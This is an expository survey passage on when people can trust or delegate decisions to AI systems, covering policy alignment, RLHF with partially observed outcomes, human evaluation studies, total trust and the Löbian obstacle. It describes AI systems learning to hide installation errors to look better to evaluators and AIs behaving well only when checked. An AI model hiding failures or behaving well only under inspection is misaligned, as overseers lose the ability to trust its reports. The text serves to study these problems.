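Demski admits two weaknesses in this answer, the first being that people could still fail to understand a policy written as a computer program. "Simulate every possible pipe layout and build the one that scores best" fits on one line, but nobody could tell from reading it which layout they would get. Demski's own criterion is about as compact as a description of a policy can be. A human who reads it would learn what the AI is aiming at, but not what it will do, such as whether it will dig up their street.

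The other weakness is that it's unclear what it would mean to represent a policy correctly in a form people understand. A summary has to leave things out, and we need some way to tell which omissions matter. Suppose the human reads that the AI will build only if e turns up, a policy worth +3 by their probabilities and utilities. In fact the AI will also build on certain rare records, to which P_H gives a total probability of 0.01, so the summary is accurate 99 per cent of the time. On those records the work always goes wrong. If it goes wrong in the ordinary way, at −10, the policy is worth 2.9 and the summary was good enough. If it poisons the water supply, at −1,000, the policy is worth −7.

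A good summary should presumably preserve the policy's expected utility under P_H and U_H, not just describe most of its actions. But to confirm that it does, someone would have to evaluate the full policy, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. If the AI writes the summaries and its developers reward the ones people like, the AI is also under pressure to leave out whatever would worry those people.

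### When training rewards what looks good

Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program uses their choices to infer a reward function that scores outputs, and the developers train the AI to score highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the effects of RLHF when the people comparing outputs see only part of what happened.

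Let s be a complete course of events and G(s) its value to the human. The human sees only an observation o, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which course of events produced it. The value they put on what they see is therefore

Σ_s B(s | o) × G(s)

A policy's true value, J, is the average of G(s) over every course of events it might lead to. J_obs measures how good the policy looks to the human, and is the average of their valuations of what they would see. Suppose that each course of events always produces the same observation, and that the more one option looks better than another, the more often people choose it, according to a fixed formula. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then selects a policy with the highest J_obs. If people could see everything, the selected policy would also have the highest J.

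The paper's main example is an AI that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The driver adds 1 to the human's utility, and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the AI hides the failure, because the human dislikes having failures hidden. The human reads only a log, and the AI can add a command that suppresses error messages. If only the driver appears in the log, the human can't tell whether the AI stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

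The table gives the values in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when the human reads a log that mentions only the driver, they assign a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully one time in ten, and the human assigns a hidden failure a probability of 0.9.

| After installing the driver, the AI | True value, trusting human | Apparent value, trusting human | True value, suspicious human | Apparent value, suspicious human |
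|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting human, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any error, which is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding errors is worth only 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0. But when a hidden attempt fails, the human sees the short log and values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Because this is more than 3.5, RLHF teaches the AI to hide its errors.

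Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with the truly best policy, if it looks better to the human and makes them overestimate outcomes by more on average. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

A more suspicious human would fix this case. If the human gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, logging the error would look better than hiding it. But suspicion causes a different problem when the CUDA installation will probably fail and the AI should stop after installing the driver. The suspicious human takes the short log that results from stopping as a sign of concealment and values it at −4.4. RLHF therefore trains the AI to attempt the installation anyway, because the resulting log shows that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, in which a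 policy reduces how much the human underestimates outcomes on average but has a lower true value than the best policy. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't among those that look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

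A human with coherent probabilities can still misjudge the AI's policy. For example, someone who is unsure whether the AI tends to skip hard tasks or hide its failures can coherently give a hidden failure a probability of 0.5. The human would judge the policy correctly if they knew exactly what it was and reasoned perfectly about how the world works. A human who knew that the AI always tries CUDA and always hides errors would be certain that the short log meant a failure, and would correctly value the policy at 3.0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It also makes the feedback pointless, because a human with that much knowledge could value the policy without reading any logs.

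Language models seem to show a similar pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After the training, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its responses the top rating. In a simulated marketplace, it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This fits the theory, but evaluators may simply like confident language, even when they can see that it is empty.

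### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If we knew what the evaluators believed, we could interpret their ratings correctly. For example, if someone praises the robot hand because they believe it has grasped the ball, when it is only hovering in front of it, we could treat the praise as approval of grasping, not of hovering.

Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated human whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. A version that took the human's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, the CUDA example with a trusting human, where the AI still learned to hide its errors.

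The human cannot simply judge the decision because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. Suppose the human considers the two cases equally likely when they see a success. If we add 100 to the value of a success with messages suppressed and subtract 100 from the value of an ordinary success, the average stays the same, so the human would give exactly the same feedback. But an AI trained on the altered values would suppress messages every time. In the paper, "ambiguity" means all the changes to the human's values that would not affect their feedback. More feedback of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

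In their 2025 paper, Lang and Forré replaced beliefs about whole courses of events, which nobody really has, with beliefs about features. The true worth of an output is the sum of its features' values to the human, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The human's rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly they believe each feature to be present. If we know both sets of weights, we can infer the values from the ratings and use them to calculate the output's true worth.

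In one example, computer code has four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The human rates four blocks of code without noticing that one contains a vulnerability. The ratings therefore give no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one does.

Adding a fifth block in which the human does notice a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose they rate that block, which is valid but vulnerable, at −7, and a block that seems to them valid and free of vulnerabilities at +3. A vulnerability must then be worth −10. If we know that they missed a vulnerability in the block rated +3, we can correct its score to −7.

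In general, the method recovers the human's true values if the features of every possible output are a weighted combination of the features the human believed they saw in the examples. So the human doesn't have to understand every output, but they do have to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If they never notice some feature, their values remain ambiguous unless we know something about them in advance. In another example, an evaluator watches a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one, so the ratings don't determine whether pressing the button in one position is better than pressing it in the mirror-image position. If we can assume that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, the ambiguity disappears.

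Nobody has a list of a person's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré suggest a substitute. Developers would use the internal activity of a highly capable AI model as the features. They would also make a second version with the evaluator's blind spots, perhaps by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or by using a less capable snapshot from earlier in its training. They would fit the values to the ratings using the version with blind spots, then apply those values using the capable version. It is enough that the substitute can express any values and ratings the human's real features could and leaves no ambiguity of its own, even if it doesn't match those features one for one.

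Lang and Forré describe the imitation of human blind spots as the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested any of it. The proposal also depends on the capable model being right about what the outputs contain, which the human could not check. The trained AI would use the human's values with its own picture of the facts. This is closer to value learning than to policy alignment, so Demski's objection to an AI that overrides the human's beliefs also applies.

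### How well people judge answers they cannot verify

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people in roughly the position of the human with the water plan. The participants were high-school graduates, and each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each problem came with an answer from the AI model DeepSeek R1, which was right on four of the eight. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

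The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The paper's figures imply these rates:

| Participants saw the answer and | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
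| nothing else | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| the full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did barely better than chance, which was 50 per cent, and no kind of explanation raised accuracy much past 60 per cent. The full reasoning and the one-sided argument mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Only the group that saw both sides rejected more than half of the wrong answers, which gives some reason to hope that debate between AIs can help human judges.

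Palod and colleagues' data don't support their further conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation. Each acceptance rate in the table also comes from only about 100 judgments, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. The low overall accuracy is a more secure finding.

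Participants who saw both sides were about 1.44 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, the best ratio of the five groups. If approval of the water plan were no more reliable than this, it would not be enough to justify building, because the plan's threshold is just over 1.5.

Other recent studies also found that people miss many errors. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged several AI models' answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions that none of the models had solved, the students called a wrong answer correct in 68 per cent of their judgments. They were judging which model was right, which may have encouraged them to pick one. Expertise helps, but experts still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that evaluates videos of teaching, then had experts check it. The experts caught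 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs.

People who can't check an answer may judge it by the adviser's track record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. Relying on a track record makes sense if the AI will choose its next answer the way it chose the earlier ones, but someone who can't follow its reasoning has to find out by other means whether it will.

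## When a human should expect a better-informed agent to choose well

Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can't predict its next move, but they can predict that they will lose. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character, an editor told him that nobody could write such a story. The article's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict each of its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. But they could expect it to win, because they knew it was good at searching for moves that led to won positions.

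This confidence doesn't come from predictions about individual moves. Suppose you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move in each position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would then predict the next move identically for both programs but expect different results from the game. A move you thought unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

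To predict the win, you need to know the program's goal and have evidence that it is competent. A program that searched equally well for ways to lose would be just as hard to predict move by move, and you could be just as sure that it would lose.

The same reasoning can apply to a decision the human can't follow. Let s be a state of the world before anyone acts, U_H(a, s) the value to the human of taking action a in that state, and A(s) the action the AI would take there. Handing over the decision is at least as good as making it alone if, for every action a,

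Σ_s P_H(s) × U_H(A(s), s) ≥ Σ_s P_H(s) × U_H(a, s)

The human needs beliefs about how the AI's choices vary with the facts, for example that the AI tends to build when the water plan would work and to refuse when the plan would fail. They can hold these beliefs without knowing which state is actual or what the AI will do in it.

In chess, unlike in the water plan, Deep Blue's opponent has all the evidence and lacks only the ability to do the calculation, so a coherent human could work out every move. The theorems in this area assume coherence, so they strictly apply only to an AI with more evidence than the human. To use them for an AI that has merely calculated further, we have to treat the result of a calculation as if it were an observation.

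### Good's theorem

The simplest case for deferring to an AI is when it shares the human's prior and utilities but has more evidence. The argument relies on the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, under certain conditions, a coherent person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

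Suppose the evidence will turn out to be one of e₁, e₂ and so on. If the person decides now, a single action has to serve in every case, so the decision is worth

max_a Σ_k P_H(e_k) × EU_H(a | e_k)

If they look first, they can choose a different action in each case, and the decision is worth

Σ_k P_H(e_k) × max_a EU_H(a | e_k)

Before looking at the evidence, a person can't expect less utility from choosing after they look than from choosing without looking. The action that was best before looking is still available afterwards, and the person will abandon it only for one they then expect to be at least as good. They expect more utility from looking first if there is any chance that the evidence will lead them to a better action.

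For the water plan, deciding without the sensor record is worth 0, because the human refuses the plan. Looking at the record first is worth +3, the same as the policy of building only if e turns up.

Good's proof assumes that getting the evidence takes no money, time or effort, that the person will update on it and then choose the best action, and that looking doesn't affect anything the outcome depends on. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and argues against it using a case related to Newcomb's problem, in which someone's reward depends on a prediction of their choice. The counterfactual mugging described earlier is another problem case, because a person who will see the coin and update on it expects to do worse than one who has to commit beforehand.

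Outside such cases, the theorem also applies to an AI. An AI with the human's prior and utilities will respond to each e_k with the action the human would have chosen after learning e_k. By the human's own probabilities, letting the AI decide is therefore worth exactly as much as reading the evidence personally, so delegating the water plan is also worth +3. The human never has to see the record, but must be sure that the AI has their prior and utilities and will use them properly.

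In a single decision, the AI's prior probability that the plan will work doesn't have to match the human's, as long as they agree about what the sensor record means. Finding e multiplies the AI's odds by nine, and not finding it divides them by nine. So an AI with any prior between 0.1 and 0.9 will build when it finds e and refuse when it doesn't, which is the policy worth +3. An AI with a prior outside that range will make the same choice whether or not it finds e.

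### Total trust and reflection

An AI that is safe to rely on for one decision may not be safe for another. Suppose the AI's prior is 0.6, so after finding e it gives the plan a 0.93 chance of working, while the human would give it 0.857. With the original utilities, this disagreement does not change the decision. But if a failed rebuild were worth −90, building would require a 0.9 chance of success. The AI would build after finding e, and that policy has an expected utility of 0.36 × 10 − 0.06 × 90 = −1.8 under the human's probabilities.

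Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what a person must believe about an expert to prefer the expert's choice in every decision. They assume that the expert chooses by the person's utilities and that there are finitely many possible states. Let E_H(X) be the human's expectation of some quantity X, and E_A(X) the AI's. The human totally trusts the AI if, for every quantity X and every number t,

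E_H(X | E_A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If the human learns that the AI's expectation of X is at least t, the human's own expectation of X must also be at least t. X could be the number of litres that will leak, or the utility of building. If X is 1 when the plan works and 0 when it fails, its expectation is the probability of success. The AI with the prior of 0.6 fails this test when t is 0.93, because when the human learns that the AI's probability of success is at least 0.93, the human's own probability is only 0.857.

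Dorst and colleagues prove that a human totally trusts an AI exactly when the human expects, in every decision problem, to do at least as well by deferring to it as by choosing without it. With two options, the proof is short. Let D be the amount by which the first option is better than the second according to U_H. The AI chooses the first when E_A(D) is at least 0. Total trust then implies that the human's expectation of D in those cases is also at least 0, so the human expects to do at least as well by deferring as by always taking the second option. Total trust also implies a mirror-image condition, which covers the cases in which the AI chooses the second. Conversely, if total trust fails for some X and t, we can offer the AI a choice between X and a guaranteed payment slightly below t. The AI will take X whenever it expects at least t from it, and the human will expect to do worse in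 those cases than by taking the payment.

A person can trust an expert's probability for every yes-or-no question and still expect the expert to choose badly. Dorst and colleagues describe such a person, who gives three possible worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The person is offered a bet that pays 29 in the first world, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert values the bet at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which world is actual, and so always takes it. The person values it at −0.26 and so expects to do better by declining.

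The traditional standard for deferring to an expert is stricter than total trust. It is called reflection, and requires that

P_H(· | P_A = p) = p

Reflection requires a human who learns that the AI's probability function is p to adopt p. This is impossible if the AI might doubt its own reliability. Suppose a water authority has two AI models and plans to rely on whichever reads sensor records better, but does not know which one that is. The better model gives itself only a 0.8 chance of being the better one. If the human supposes that this model is the better one, they must give that supposition probability 1, but reflection requires them to adopt the model's 0.8. So nobody can fully reflect an expert that they think might have such doubts. Under a theory of deference based on reflection, an AI would count as less trustworthy if it admitted that another system might be right.

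Total trust allows for these doubts. In one of the paper's examples, a person considers worlds a and b equally likely. The expert assigns probability 0.9 to a if a is actual, and 0.8 to b if b is actual. The person can't reflect this expert, because on hearing "0.9 for a" they would be certain of a. But the expert is closer to the truth than the person in either world, so the person totally trusts it.

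Under a weaker rule, called New Reflection, the person adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule permits deferring to experts whose opinions lead to bad decisions. For example, an expert might give probability 0.8 to whichever of two worlds is not actual. It would correct itself if it learned that it was the expert, so the rule permits deferring to it. But it will lose any even bet on which world is actual, and so will a person who uses its uncorrected opinions to decide how to bet.

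People rarely need to trust anyone about everything. *local trust*, an essay based on the paper, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who always gives rain a chance of 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent. Your own estimate is 40 per cent. When Alice says 75, you think the true chance is 70, so you don't reflect her. But you think it rains on 75 per cent of the days when she says either 75 or 100, and you totally trust her about rain. If you have to decide whether to hand her your bets before hearing the forecast, you should hand them over whatever the stakes. If you can hear the forecast first, you can do better by using 70 when she says 75.

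This gap between trust and reflection can exist even if Alice is certain of her own opinions, because you trust her only about rain. If you trusted such an expert about every question, you would have to reflect that expert.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own by every reasonable measure, where a reasonable measure is one that gives people no incentive to misreport their estimates. Expecting the expert to be more accurate by one measure isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which a person expects the expert to have the lower squared error, a common measure of accuracy, on every proposition. But when the person learns that the expert assigns one of the possibilities a probability of at least 0.9, the person assigns it only 0.8. An AI that beats people on a benchmark with a single scoring rule may therefore be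 the wrong one to rely on when a decision depends on the difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

### What delegation is worth when the AI's values are uncertain

Total trust concerns beliefs and takes the AI's values for granted. In the water case, the AI's signal is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the plan would work or fail. An AI with the human's values that acts on this signal is worth 3.6 − 0.6 = +3, against 0 if the human decides alone. Now suppose the human thinks there is a probability m that the AI will do the opposite and build exactly when its signal says the plan will fail. That policy is worth 0.4 − 5.4 = −5. Delegating is then worth

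3(1 − m) − 5m = 3 − 8m

which is positive only if m is below 0.375. At that limit, the human who hears "build" gives the plan exactly a 0.5 chance of working, so they have no reason to prefer building to refusing.

The AI's recommendation is also evidence about whether it shares the human's values. Because the human starts out thinking that the plan will probably fail, they expect an AI with their values to recommend building 42 per cent of the time, and one that inverts its signal to do so 58 per cent of the time. If m, the human's probability that the AI inverts its signal, was 0.2 beforehand, it rises to about 0.26 when the human hears "build". As with Deep Blue and RandomBlue, a surprising choice may be a sign that the chooser knows more or that something is wrong with it.

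Suppose next that a misaligned AI wouldn't merely build at the wrong time but would cause a loss of 1,000, for example by poisoning the supply. Delegating would then be worth 3(1 − m) − 1,000m, and m would have to be below 3/1,003, or about 0.003. Greater accuracy barely helps:

| Signal is right | Value if the AI is aligned | Value if it inverts its signal | Highest acceptable m | Highest acceptable m if it could cause a loss of 1,000 |
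|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 90% of the time | +3 | −5 | 0.375 | 0.003 |
| always | +4 | −6 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The human gives the plan a 0.4 chance of working and values a success at 10, so even an AI that was never wrong about the plan could raise the human's expected utility by at most 4. The possible loss has no such limit, and a more accurate AI that means to do harm is better at doing it, as the third column shows.

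*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) develops a general account of such trade-offs for a human who is uncertain about an AI's accuracy, its values, and its reach, meaning the range of options open to it. The loss of 1,000 depends partly on reach, since an AI that can only say "build" or "don't build" has fewer ways to poison anyone than one that runs the treatment works.

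Their main theorem covers delegating every decision in a rich enough range. If the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, delegating them all makes sense only if the human, on learning exactly what those beliefs and values are, would never prefer one action to another unless the AI did too. Otherwise, the range would include a decision the human would rather make themselves. An AI that met Demski's standard would satisfy this condition, at least outside cases like counterfactual mugging, because it would rank actions by P_H and U_H given its evidence. In practice, an AI's grasp of P_H and U_H will be imperfect, so the theorem is a strong argument against delegating every decision.

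Limited delegation can survive considerable misalignment. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Alice, who wants the highest average winnings, would leave it shut, since opening it is worth −$12.50. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding. His values differ from hers, because for him gains and losses count only as the square root of their size. He opens the box if he has ruled out −$400 or $25, and his choices are worth about $22.92 to Alice on average. She should therefore let him decide if he charges less than that. (Herrmann and colleagues set his fee at $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but a direct calculation of her winnings doesn't support this.)

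An agent's access to options the human lacks can also be a reason to delegate. In another of their examples, Bob shares Alice's beliefs and values but can open two profitable boxes that she can't. If each faces a box chosen at random from those they can open, Bob wins 1.9 on average and Alice about 0.67.

Unlike delegating, hearing the AI's recommendation and keeping the final say can't lower the human's expected utility, judged by their own probabilities and utilities. This follows from Good's theorem, since the human can ignore the recommendation. If m were above 0.625, they could gain by doing the opposite of what the AI recommended. But the option to ignore the AI gives little protection when the recommendation is a list of 3,000 valve settings. The human can refuse the list, but approving it delegates the choice of settings, even if they keep a formal veto.

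### Where the evidence about the AI would come from

The calculation depends on m, and people can easily get m wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who faces an unfamiliar problem and can pay to study it, act without studying it, or delegate to an AI for free. The person's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one best for them. Suppose acting without studying the problem loses 4 on average and studying it costs 3. The person thinks the AI's choice will be off by 1, but it will be off by 2.5. They expect to lose 1 by delegating but lose 6.25, which is more than the average loss from acting without studying.

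An obvious remedy is to look at the AI's record. Suppose the human starts with m at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4 that the AI is misaligned, and first tries it on small projects where engineers can check each decision. An aligned AI gets 90 per cent of these decisions right and one that inverts its signal gets 10 per cent right, so every correct decision divides the odds by nine. After two correct decisions the odds are 1 to 324, just short of what the human needs if a misaligned AI could cause a loss of 1,000. After three they are 1 to 2,916, more than enough.

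This works only because we assumed that the misaligned AI would behave as badly on small projects as on the big one. Suppose instead the human believes that half of misaligned AIs would behave perfectly well whenever engineers could check them. A long record of success rules out the other half but not these. The odds never fall below 1 to 8, so m never falls below about 0.11, even after a million correct decisions. That is low enough for the ordinary water plan, where the limit is 0.375, but nearly 40 times too high when the loss could be 1,000. To get m below 0.003 from the record alone, the human must already believe that fewer than about 1 in 83 misaligned AIs would behave well only when checked.

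An AI can fall into this group without plotting anything. In Lang and colleagues' software example, training on human feedback taught the AI to hide errors because the hidden errors didn't lower its ratings. The people who gave the ratings would judge such an AI's record excellent. The same problem arises when we infer an agent's goals from the past consequences of its actions. Arbital suggests that if we can compactly describe what an agent's actions have achieved so far, we might infer that this is its goal. But "serves the human" and "does whatever passes inspection" are both compact, and both fit if we have seen only the inspections.

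A record on checkable decisions also provides little evidence about other subjects. As *local trust* points out, someone who relies on the National Weather Service for rain should probably ignore it if it starts forecasting Nvidia's share price ten years ahead. The definition of total trust does not imply that trust on one question extends to another. If the human thinks that the AI reads soil sensors and predicts household demand by the same reliable method, success at the first is evidence about the second, but the human needs grounds other than the record for thinking so.

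Learning from the outcomes of uncheckable decisions can cause serious harm when those decisions are dangerous. In the extended version, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat delegation as a repeated choice in which the human tries the AI, sees how things turn out and adjusts. This converged on the best policy in preliminary simulations, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Someone who initially considers every rate of disaster equally likely would need to see 333 decisions in which the AI could have caused a disaster but didn't before they put the chance of disaster on the next one below 0.003.

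Records are more informative when the AI can't tell which decisions people will check. Suppose engineers could verify any decision in a few months, but have time to verify only one in fifty. If they choose which ones after the AI has decided, and the AI can't predict their choice, then the checked decisions are a fair sample of the rest, and the AI can't behave well only on the decisions that will be checked. Waiting can also help, because some decisions become checkable later. One working water system is only about twice as likely after a decision based on e as after a decision based on nothing, but ten working systems in a row are about 2,000 times as likely after decisions based on e.

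Neither method works for decisions that nobody could verify no matter what resources they had, or whose results would arrive too late to matter. The human's confidence in those decisions has to rest on something they share with the checked decisions, such as the rule the AI uses to make both or the values it applies in both.

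## Proving trust from how an agent decides

If an AI makes all its decisions by one rule, a proof about that rule would also cover the decisions nobody can check. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that even extensive tests are not enough for a very capable AI, and that people also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well outside the tests. In one of their examples, a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, so the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without them.

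### Reasoning about choices nobody can predict

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. A chess player has this uncertainty, called Vingean uncertainty, about Deep Blue. Likewise, people have to approve an AI's design without knowing exactly what the AI will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do. A proof that the AI can be trusted therefore can't start from a list of its future actions.

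A proof can cover the AI's observations, internal states and actions, but only in general terms. For example, it could conclude that "whatever setting the AI chooses by this rule, no pipe will burst". It shouldn't conclude that "the AI will open valve 412 halfway, and no pipe will burst", because someone who could predict that setting would hardly need the AI. In logical terms, the observations, states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

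The principle applies only to reasoners with limited time. A commenter on the Arbital page correctly objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by running its program with pencil and paper, but this would take far too long.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for proofs of this kind for AIs that build their own successors. Such an AI is in a similar position to a human who has to approve an AI, but its task should be easier because it can give the successor its own goal and way of reasoning.

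Their agents act only on proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine as a forerunner. That machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

Suppose an AI runs the region's valves and changes a setting only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the change is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Before it does, it needs to prove:

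For every action a, if the new program takes a, then a is safe.

From the new program's code, it can prove something slightly different:

For every action a, if the new program takes a, then T proves that a is safe.

To close the gap, the old AI must prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. It has relied on T's proofs all along, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T also proves X.

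□X means "T proves X". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) sets out the conditions for Löb's theorem. First, if T proves X, then T also proves □X. Second, T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. Third, T proves that if □X, then □□X. Finally, T must allow sentences that refer to themselves, which lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → X, or "if T proves L, then X".

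Now suppose T proves □X → X.

1. If T proved L, it would prove □L → X, because that is what L amounts to. It would also prove □L, and therefore X. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □X.
2. Combining this with □X → X, T proves □L → X.
3. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T therefore also proves □L, and by step 2 it proves X.

Let X be the claim that an action, such as opening valve 412, is safe. If T could prove, for every action, that a proof of X guarantees X, then T would prove every action safe, including those that burst the mains. A trustworthy T therefore can't prove the general statement the old AI needs. Vinge's principle also prevents the old AI from approving the new program by working out each action the program will take and proving it safe.

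The problem extends beyond agents that search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

The old AI could also use a stronger formal system than its successor, strong enough to prove that T is sound. But then every generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions that avoid this, in which no agent in an infinite sequence falls below a set level of deductive power. It calls them clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". It instead suggests letting the second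 agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions as they arrive, rather than vouch in advance for everything the second might conclude. For the valves, the slower AI would have to approve every change.

Trusting a successor without any proof leads to a different problem. Suppose a worn valve needs replacing at some point, and each AI can either replace it or leave it to the next. If each one trusts its successor to do it, they may all put the job off forever. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, calls this the procrastination paradox.

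### From proofs to expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits him with this but notes that he didn't use it to prove that any agent tiles. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect at least as much utility from leaving its successor alone as from changing it. It doesn't have to prove that all the successor's conclusions are true.

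To use this idea, researchers first had to find a way for an agent to have probabilities about itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, in which Demski sets out his research plans, describes one solution, reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that let a computation look up the output of any computation, including itself. But an agent with such a device can foresee everything its successor will do, so we can learn little about trust between real agents from its trust in the successor.

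A commenter under that post, apparently Demski, reports losing interest in the Löbian approach and argues that trying to prove every action safe is worse than proving safety properties of the whole system.

### Trust as leaving the other agent alone

*Understanding Trust* defines a trustor as trusting a trustee if the trustor, given the chance to modify the trustee, would not prefer to do so. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

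The AI that builds the water system only if it finds e has a policy worth +3 by P_H and U_H. The human could change it to build always (−2), never (0) or only without e (−5). None of these is better, so the human trusts the AI. An AI with a prior of 0.95 builds whether or not it finds e. The human would rather it never built, so they don't trust it. But if the only available change were to make it build exactly when e is absent, the human would leave it unchanged and count as trusting it. Total trust is more demanding because it has to hold in every decision problem.

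A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions in this sense, even when the available modifications could remove the property. Demski and colleagues hope to apply such theorems to four pairs:

| Trustor | Trustee | What a theorem could establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | Whether an AI would keep its safety properties when it could change itself |
| Any agent | Any agent | Whether a decision theory recommends switching to another one |
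| Human | AI | Whether people would have reason to wish an AI had a different design |
| AI | Human | Whether an AI would leave people alone when they want to change it or shut it down |

The human-to-AI question is close to the one Demski asked in *Policy Alignment*.

### Three theorems about self-trust

The theorems concern versions of UDT, which Wei Dai introduced. In his original version, UDT 1.0, the agent considers one observation at a time. Let p be its prior, u its utility and π* its own policy, whatever that turns out to be. When it observes o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

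E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

This is the policy alignment formula with the agent's own probabilities and utilities in place of the human's. Dai later proposed UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once.

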